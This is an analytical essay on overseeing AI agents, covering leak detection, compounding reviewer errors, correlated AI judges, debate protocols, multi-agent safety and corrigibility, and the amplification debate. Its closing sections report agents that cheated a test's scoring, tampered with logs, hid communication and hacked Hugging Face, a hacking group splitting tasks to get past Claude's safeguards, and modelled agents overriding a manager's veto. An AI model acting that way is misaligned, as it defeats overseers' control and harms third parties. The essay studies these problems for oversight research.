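The paper does not report how often the judges objected to pairs of harmless runs in the side-by-side test, and a judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30. Such indiscriminate objection seems unlikely for most of these models, but an overseer planning to rely on comparisons would need to know the false-alarm rate. The test also had only ten distinct scenarios, and the repetitions mainly measured whether each judge was consistent.

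The researchers built the leaking runs for this test, so the results don't show whether agents behave this way. To find out, they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent. They kept the free hours fixed, varied only the hidden reason, and set out their plan in advance. They required the agent to share times in most episodes, so that it couldn't pass by refusing to help. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate per episode.

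That bound is better understood as a limit on how often the reason visibly changed what the agent offered, because by the team's theorem no single episode can contain a demonstrable leak. A slight statistical preference for some slots could have gone undetected in a sample of this size.

The first analysis had reported a significant hidden signal that was stable across repetitions. But when the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that appeared in only one of the two phrasings. The comparison's reliability depends on the choice of α, and here the software was comparing wording that had nothing to do with the policy.

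### Comparing runs, or keeping the reason out of reach

The theorem covers one class of policy. Pandey and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of violation and count only one, violation of the purpose condition, as undetectable without comparing runs. A single-run monitor with enough information can catch six of the others exactly, including straying from the task and exceeding the user's consent. It can also catch the seventh, in which data labelled as confidential flows into a message, but with some false alarms. The accompanying evidence is also limited, since the formal models were small, the tasks were synthetic, and the tests of agents' own behaviour covered only a few models. The proof doesn't depend on that evidence, but it doesn't estimate how often real agents break the purpose condition.

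The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues provides some evidence that training can produce this behaviour. The researchers exposed the hidden influence of an applicant's nationality by changing only the nationality, which is the kind of comparison the theorem requires.

An overseer who wants to detect such violations has three options. One is to accept false alarms, for instance by having a person review every offer made after the assistant has read the reasons. This is practical if offers are rare, but the assistant saves little work if someone has to check every offer.

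Another option is to audit the agent offline, as the team did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An audit can use as many invented calendars as the overseer likes without risking anyone's privacy. But the result applies only to the agent as tested, and a new model may behave differently.

The remaining option is to compare runs while the agent is in use. Before an offer goes out, a monitor could rerun the assistant on a copy of the calendar with the reasons changed and check whether the offer stays the same. This at least doubles the computation, and random choices make the results harder to interpret. An assistant that picked between two slots by tossing a coin would make different offers in half of these comparisons without leaking anything. The overseer therefore needs many reruns and a statistical test, and no finite number of reruns can determine with certainty, for every possible agent, whether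 it leaks.

A company can sometimes avoid the problem by taking away the assistant's discretion. If the rule is always to offer the earliest free slot, the free hours determine the offer, and a per-action check can verify the offer from a single run. However, the assistant is then no longer allowed to offer a later slot for a good reason, such as leaving time for lunch.

Prevention keeps more of that flexibility. One component reads the full calendar and passes on only a list of free slots, and the assistant writes its offer from that list alone. Because the assistant never sees the reasons, they can't influence its choice, and nobody has to compare runs to check. The first component has to be trustworthy, because it could leak the same secret by marking a free hour as busy, but its job is simple enough for ordinary software. The method adds a step and loses whatever help the reasons would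 have provided, so if the user wants an hour's rest after her interview, she has to block it out herself.

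## How errors and doubts add up over many checks

Ordinary software can remove the reasons for appointments from a calendar correctly every time. But a model or person judging whether an action is safe will sometimes be wrong, and a long run of actions gives them many chances to make a mistake.

Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 actions in one run, and each approved action is 99.9% likely to be safe. If failures are independent, so that one unsafe action makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 1,000 are safe is

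0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Without independence, the 99.9% says almost nothing about the run as a whole.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all 1,000 actions are safe |
|---|---|
| Every run contains exactly one unsafe action, equally likely to be any of the 1,000 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 37% |
| In one run out of 1,000 every action is unsafe, and in the others none is | 99.9% |

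In each row, an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe and a run contains one unsafe action on average, but the rows differ in how unsafe actions are spread across runs. A company that loses $50 for every bad order loses the same amount in the long run in every row. But if a single leaked file would ruin the company, it is much better off in the bottom row.

The 37% figure also holds if each action has a 99.9% chance of being safe given that all the earlier ones were safe, because the chance that the whole series is safe is the product of these conditional chances. A reviewer who reads the run so far before judging each action is estimating something close to that action's conditional chance.

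Doubt about the reviewer also changes the figure. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that the reviewer is perfect and that it lets through one unsafe action in 500. Each action is still 99.9% likely to be safe, but the chance that all 1,000 are safe rises to about 57%, because there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is perfect and every action is safe.

If failures are independent, an overseer who wants 99% confidence that a run of 1,000 actions contains no failure needs each action to fail no more than about once in 100,000. That rate is low enough even if failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, and 1,000 × 1/100,000 is 1%. It is difficult to show that a reviewer is this reliable. Even if every test is independent and resembles real use, it takes about 300,000 tests without a failure to be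 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000.

### False alarms add up as well

A stricter reviewer misses fewer unsafe actions but objects to more acceptable ones. If it wrongly objects to 1% of acceptable actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 acceptable actions is, under independence,

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

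If every alarm ends the run, only 13% of the runs that comply with the policy will finish. If every alarm goes to a person instead, almost all the alarms that person sees will be false. Suppose one run in 1,000 breaks the policy and the reviewer always catches it. Over 1,000 runs, the person will get alarms from that run and from about 865 runs that complied. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, even though every session contained one, whereas this person would rarely see a real violation.

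To keep the chance of a false alarm over 200 steps at 5%, the rate per step has to be about one in 4,000. As with missed actions, the same average rate affects fewer runs if the errors cluster. For example, a reviewer that objects only to one unusual type of task will interrupt a few runs many times and the rest not at all.

### Is a second reviewer worth having?

The overseer could require two reviewers to approve every action. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action one time in 100, and a reviewer misses 3% of unsafe actions. With one reviewer, three actions in 10,000 are unsafe and get through, so a run of 1,000 actions has a 74% chance of containing none, if misses on different actions are independent. If a second reviewer also misses 3%, independently of the first, both will miss 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of unsafe actions. About one action in 110,000 is then unsafe and gets through, and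 the chance of a clean run rises to 99%. But if both reviewers always miss the same actions, the chance stays at 74%.

Recent measurements suggest that AI reviewers share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

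n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, it gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the human annotators had disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be on questions without a clear answer. But the result was similar on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

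*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that better models had more errors in common. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on the same kind of question, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already reported that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, which matters if the reviewer and the agent are versions of the same model.

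Leading models shared few errors with the small ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a judge from each group. Combining them didn't always help, because the small models are often wrong. On general questions, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. On questions about the safety of responses, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

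These correlations change the value of the second reviewer considerably:

| Correlation between the two reviewers' misses | Unsafe actions that both miss | Chance that a run of 1,000 actions is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 99% |
| 0.07 | 0.29% | 97% |
| 0.39 | 1.2% | 88% |
| 0.56 | 1.7% | 84% |

The table assumes that each reviewer misses 3%, which would be hard for a small model to achieve. The correlations come from judging sentences and chatbot responses, and nobody knows whether they are the same for rare, dangerous actions. But even a modest correlation would make it much more common for both reviewers to miss the same action, because independent reviewers would rarely do so.

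Correlation between errors can therefore help or hurt. When one reviewer's errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are free of errors, but when two reviewers make errors on the same actions, more unsafe actions get past both.

### Believing each step and doubting the whole

Suppose the overseer has approved all 1,000 actions and someone asks whether the run was safe. Philosophers have studied this as a puzzle about rational belief. In 1961 Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Ticket 1 is 99.9% likely to lose, so it seems rational to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. Anyone who combines these beliefs has to accept that no ticket will win, despite knowing that one will. An overseer who knows that every run contains exactly one unsafe action is in the same position.

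The lottery paradox arises because three plausible principles can't all be true:

1. It is rational to accept a claim that is very likely to be true.
2. If it is rational to accept each of several claims, it is rational to accept them all together.
3. It is never rational to accept a contradiction.

David Makinson described a related case, the preface paradox, in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that books like hers nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. She seems rational, yet her beliefs can't all be true. Most overseers are more like this author than like someone holding lottery tickets. Experience suggests that a run contains a mistake, though no rule guarantees it, and the overseer has some evidence about each action beyond the general odds.

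Kyburg rejected the second principle, which is agglomeration for beliefs instead of permissions. On his view, the overseer can stand by every approval and still believe that the run probably contains an unsafe action, so approving every action doesn't amount to approving the run. Critics object that people have to combine beliefs to reason, since any argument with two premises requires it. A defender can answer that combining a few beliefs is usually harmless. If ten claims are each 99.9% likely, the probability that all of them are true is at least 99%, whether or not the claims are independent. The danger comes from combining hundreds of claims while forgetting that each is slightly uncertain.

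Others reject the first principle. A ticket holder knows the odds but nothing specific about her own ticket, and perhaps odds alone never justify outright belief. If so, a reviewer who approves an order only because 99.9% of such orders are fine is not justified in believing that this one is fine without looking at it. This deals with the lottery paradox but helps less with the preface paradox, because the author has checked every statement and should still expect a mistake.

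Another option is to set the required probability according to how many claims are at stake. A probability of 99.9% might be enough to accept an action as safe in a run of ten actions but not in a run of 1,000. This is strange as a theory of belief, since whether someone may believe that a desk order is safe would depend on how many chairs the agent ordered afterwards. It is still a sensible rule for oversight, because small chances of error add up over a long run, so each step needs to meet a stricter standard.

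The most radical response is to do without outright belief and use only probabilities. The overseer is then 99.9% confident that each action is safe and 37% confident that the whole run is, and there is no paradox. A reviewer following this approach should report its confidence in each action as well as its decision to allow or block it. The overseer can allow an action without believing that it is safe, as long as the benefit is worth the risk. It can reasonably take a 0.1% risk 1,000 times, provided that the company is prepared for the one unsafe action it should expect.

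### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The preface writer made her mistakes by accident. Someone who wants others to accept a false conclusion can hide a mistake on purpose, and an AI system could do this when arguing that its plan is safe.

Researchers came across this problem while testing debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges. The debaters repeatedly narrow their argument to a disputed part of the previous claim until the question is small enough for the judge to settle. If one debater defends a large piece of software, for example, the other might dispute what one function returns, then what one line of it does. In the end, the judge might only need to look up which version of a software library the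 company uses.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong, so the honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being false.

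Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to attack without knowing roughly where the factors lie. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and nearly every part the judge examines will contain no factor, as claimed.

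Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. In the general recipe they describe, the dishonest debater supports the answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

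An honest debater may also need a long chain of steps that would fail if any one were false, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge will find honest and dishonest arguments hard to tell apart, because almost every step in the dishonest one is correct too. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust such arguments only if they are short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws.

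### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to spare the honest debater from having to find the flaw. They give the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its answer into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
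3. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and earns more when the error is larger. In the middle rounds, the error is the gap between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, it is the gap between the estimator's probability and the person's judgement.

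Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true, but gives no chance to all four being true together. It can do this for RSA-2048 because the quick test has shown that the number isn't prime. The prover must then point to a probability that is wrong in a particular direction, and it can only guess. Like the author of the preface, the estimator thinks that each claim is probably true but that they aren't all true, and here that is enough to defeat a dishonest prover.

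Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator keeps the prover from gaining much by giving wrong answers. The computing power this estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims the prover makes at a time, but it is only moderately more than the prover's when that number is small. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong.

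An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this takes two further assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. Suppose errors change the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are related,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, because errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) to overturn the majority. If each favourable study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

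The claim that all 1,000 actions in a run are safe has ρ = 1,000, because a single unsafe action makes it false. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, ρ × ε is 1, so under the formula the claim could be certain to be false. The top row of the first table shows this case, in which every run contains one unsafe action. "Every step was safe" is therefore among the least stable claims an agent could ask an overseer to accept.

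If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject even a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true from false conclusions that rest on such arguments.

### Corrections, a simpler protocol and an experiment

The main theorem in the paper's 2025 version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it, and the definition above is theirs. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post whose author says no specialist has checked it, discusses another weakness of that version. To make arguments stable, the 2025 version took a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and assumed the pieces were independent. The paper acknowledged that the protocol couldn't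 verify this. Like Kohli's nine judges, five studies that rely on the same faulty dataset are not independent.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol, presented in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. For example, if 50 of 99 studies support a drug, a single flawed study could overturn the majority. If the argument is stable enough, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there.

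If the original claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so a debate of d rounds exposes the falsehood with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least one in 64, so about 290 debates are enough for a 99% chance of exposing it. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking everything would require judging 99³ = 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

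The saving disappears when the claim is that every one of many steps is correct. The first debater could divide 1,000 actions into halves, then quarters, and so on, which makes each split fairly stable, with ρ = 2. But it takes about ten rounds to reach a single action, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so there are about as many debates as actions. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers.

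Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. They report that training didn't lead to truthful reasoning, and that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But both debaters were versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The researchers also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the theory it plays directly against the prover. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it is weak evidence of how the protocol would work with capable models.

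### Needing fewer steps to be right

An overseer can often reduce risk more by making individual errors recoverable than by adding reviewers. If each approved action is 99.9% likely to be safe and errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 actions are safe is about 37%. But suppose the company can undo all but ten of them. With the same reviewer, the chance that none of those ten does lasting damage is at least 99%, whether or not the errors are independent.

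Tolerating a few errors has a similar effect. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookkeeping entries, each 99.9% likely to be right, and the accounts are unusable only if ten or more entries are wrong. A run has one wrong entry on average, so at most one run in ten can have ten or more. If the errors are independent, this happens in about one run in ten million.

This works better for safety than for legitimacy, because getting the money back after an unauthorised payment doesn't make the payment authorised.

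## Safe agents that are unsafe as a group

A company can also divide a job among several agents, each with its own tools and permissions. The overseer may approve the agents one at a time and conclude that the group is safe because each member is. This is the fallacy of composition again, applied to agents instead of single actions.

Suppose a hospital uses one agent to read patient records and summarise them for doctors, and another to write its public website. The first can't send anything outside the hospital, and the second can't open a record. Neither could publish a patient's diagnosis by itself, but if the first can pass text to the second, they can do it together. Both agents could stay within their permissions and still make a disclosure the hospital never authorised.

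### A capability that takes two agents

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. His model consists of capabilities and rules. Each rule lists some capabilities, and an agent that has all of them gains one or more others. The closure of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), is everything an agent that starts with A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, an agent with A is safe when

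cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

which means that nothing it can reach is forbidden. The theorem is that two sets can both be safe while their union is unsafe. The hospital needs only one rule to prove it, that reading records and publishing text together make it possible to publish records:

- cl({read}) = {read}
- cl({publish}) = {publish}
- cl({read, publish}) = {read, publish, publish records}

The result depends on the "and" in that rule. If every rule had a single precondition, any chain of rules leading to a forbidden capability would start from one capability held by some agent in the group. That agent could follow the whole chain alone, so it would not have been safe. A diagram that shows only which single capability leads to which other can't represent the hospital's problem, unless somebody adds an artificial entry for "reading and publishing".

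Such conditions are common in ordinary work. For instance, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. Spera found at least one such condition in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections. He identified many of them with an automated rule, and nearly all were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents become dangerous in combination.

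Spera describes the theorem as, to his knowledge, the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities depend on each other in this way. Only the application to AI agents and their tools is new. The underlying mathematics is old, as he concedes, and was already familiar from the if-then rules of logic programming and from Petri nets, a standard model of processes that run in parallel. Security researchers have studied attackers who combine several minor privileges for decades. McCullough had proved by 1988 that systems that each keep a secret can leak it when connected, although his result concerns a different kind of requirement. Banks use the "and" condition on purpose when they require two employees' keys to open a vault, knowing that the two employees could rob it together.

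At least one of Spera's other theorems is false as stated. It says that having more capabilities never increases how much a new one adds. But in the hospital example, an agent with no capabilities gains one when given "publish", while an agent that already has "read" gains two. Spera uses this theorem to guarantee that a simple method for choosing new capabilities works well, so that guarantee fails too. The proof about unsafe groups doesn't rely on the theorem.

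The remedy is to compute what the agents can reach together. For a given group this is fast, because the time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule book. The hospital's overseer also has to know which agents can pass things to each other. Two agents whose combined capabilities are unsafe are still safe if there is no channel between them, but a channel the overseer doesn't know about makes them unsafe even if every separate check was correct.

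People can deliberately exploit the fact that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), the group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and assigned them to other Claude agents. This got past the safeguards, which judged each subtask separately.

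### Agents that would wait alone but not together

The hospital's agents could cause harm without expecting anything of each other, but in other cases the problem comes from each agent's expectations. An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible in a group.

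They build on a model from 2017 with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting has some value u, which the agent is unsure of, and switching off has value 0. If the agent waits, the human, who knows u but makes mistakes, approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where β measures how erratic the human is. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Waiting therefore filters out many bad actions but also loses some good ones. The model counts the agent as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. When its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this is the case exactly when

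|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is unsure enough defers to the human. One that is confident, or that thinks the human very erratic, doesn't.

Agrawal and colleagues then describe a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own agent, and one marketing manager who can veto both. An agent can launch its campaign over the manager's veto, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split a budget 40/60, for a combined value of 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects that, run alone, its own campaign would be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign.

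The table gives the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents intend to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can now do better by changing its choice alone, so both launching is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table. Each agent overrides the manager because, if it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

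The threshold explains why the agents become so much less willing to wait. If agent 2 is certain to launch, agent 1's campaign changes the result from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, a difference of 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, and would defer only if the expected difference were at most 0.16.

Corrigible agents stay corrigible as a group if the values of their actions add up. If each campaign had its own budget and running both were worth u₁ + u₂, the other agent's choice would add the same amount to all three of an agent's options and couldn't change which was best. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. But a small departure from additivity can break it. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would value it at 0.55 once the other launched, and would stop waiting.

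The model has one human and two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting would be at least as good as launching, no matter what the other agent did.

The word "corrigible" also means less here than it seems to, because the test for a single agent covers only what it does when the other agent has switched off. An overseer who also tested each agent against one that was about to launch would have discovered the problem. These agents also wait only when they calculate that waiting is the better choice. An agent that waited as a fixed rule would do so whatever the other agents did, so a group of such agents would wait too. The result seems to me more a reason to distrust deference that rests on a calculation than a reason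 to think that deferential agents can't form a deferential group.

Launching is illegitimate in any case. Both campaigns might turn a profit, but the manager never agreed to either.

### Whiff and Poof

The advertising agents disagree about which campaign is good, but agents can also do badly together when they agree about everything and want the same outcome. The standard example comes from the philosopher Donald Regan's 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and must decide separately whether to push it.

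| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, and the outcome is 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, the outcome would have been 0, so Whiff did the best thing available given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. A judge who assesses each of them by the consequences of their own act would find no fault with either, even though they could have produced 10 by both pushing.

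York's two drugs raised a similar problem, but York could decide on both injections at once. That is why Portmore could evaluate York's whole course of action first, and why Chappell could tell a driver to decide about the brake and the wheel together. Neither solution works for Whiff and Poof, because Whiff can decide only whether he himself pushes, and not pushing is his best complete option as long as Poof doesn't push.

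A rule that everyone should push doesn't solve the problem either, because if Poof ignores the rule, Whiff lowers the outcome to 0 by following it. Regan proposed that each agent find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the cooperators' best available plan, given what the non-cooperators will do. He argued that to guarantee the best achievable outcome, a theory has to tell agents how to take account of one another as well as which acts to perform.

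If Whiff and Poof can't communicate, Whiff has to guess whether Poof will push. If p is the chance that it will, pushing is worth 10p to Whiff on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is above 37.5%. One believable message from Poof would usually be enough for Whiff to decide.

An earlier version of the off-switch paper by Agrawal and colleagues contains a similar game. Two countries have AI systems that respond to cyber threats, and each system would wait for its own government if the other were switched off. If both wait, each country gets 6 through joint diplomacy. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The numbers are invented, and the countries, unlike Whiff and Poof, are rivals. But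 in both games, two agents can be stuck with a poor result that neither can improve alone, and someone who inspected either agent's choice, taking the other's as given, would find no mistake.

### Can aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Some researchers hope to build a very capable AI system out of many weaker ones that people already trust. In Christiano's version, which he calls amplification, many copies of a modestly capable but aligned system (one that tries to do what people want) work together to answer questions that no single copy could. Developers then train a new system to imitate the group, and repeat the process with the new system. In 2018, Christiano debated this plan in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher.

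Yudkowsky's main argument adapts the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle argued that following such instructions isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, and he saw no reason to expect a part's alignment to carry over to the whole any more reliably than the man's ignorance does.

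If thousands of decent people each operate one small piece of a huge computer, and nobody knows what it is computing, their decency can't affect the result. Even if they are allowed to depart from their instructions when something seems wrong, they can't use that freedom well, because they don't understand what the computer is doing. In Yudkowsky's example, agents that each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, together devise an advanced method for training neural networks. No agent would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or harm. Yudkowsky concluded that the plan needed some further premise and asked Christiano what it was.

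Christiano replied that he had never relied on the assumption that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures rather than from merely combining parts. These pressures are processes that favour whatever scores well by some standard, whether or not people would want it. His plan was to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat.

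Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could keep such pressures out. A large enough group might in effect run a search for whatever makes its members express approval, and the search could find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that his plan works only if the group can become more capable without it. He later said he worried about pressures such as ideas that persist because they spread well, and optimisation that the group's members carry out deliberately to stay competitive but may be unable to align. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far difficult thinking can be broken into pieces, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

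In a 2017 discussion, Christiano had described his aim as maintaining alignment as an inductive invariant, meaning that each increase in capability would preserve it. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, he wrote, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the best aligned system available would never be far behind the one in training. Another participant, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, replied that even the first step might require a learning system powerful enough for dangerous goals to develop inside it. He also expected that a less careful developer would reach 200 first by a more direct route. Christiano answered that the first step needs only an AI much like those that already existed.

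Anyone can check that the purchasing agent is within budget by adding up its orders. The comparison with invariants is helpful mostly because it shows that nobody has a test of that kind for alignment. The induction also fails if a single step doesn't preserve alignment, which becomes more likely as the number of steps grows.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, and Christiano accepted that. It doesn't show that developers can't exclude the pressures Christiano described. Whether they can as systems become more capable is an empirical question, and it was still open when agents at OpenAI began to coordinate without permission.

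### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, and says the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other companies' systems.

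Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They also used the board to coordinate the hack of Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues say lasted several days.

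Anderson points out that OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these evaluations and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. The incident is therefore not evidence that monitoring single actions or single agents fails against a group. Breaking into another company's computers is also unacceptable as a single action, so this was not a case of harmless actions adding up to harm. A working check might have stopped the break-in.

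The agents had also shown earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report says that they communicated through a shared internal software store in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Ordinary failures of oversight are therefore much to blame.

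Still, the group made a difference. Agents used attack methods that others had posted on the message board, and Anderson thinks this let them carry out an attack they might otherwise have failed at. As in the hospital case, one agent supplied what another lacked. Some agents also reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the board without having noticed what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

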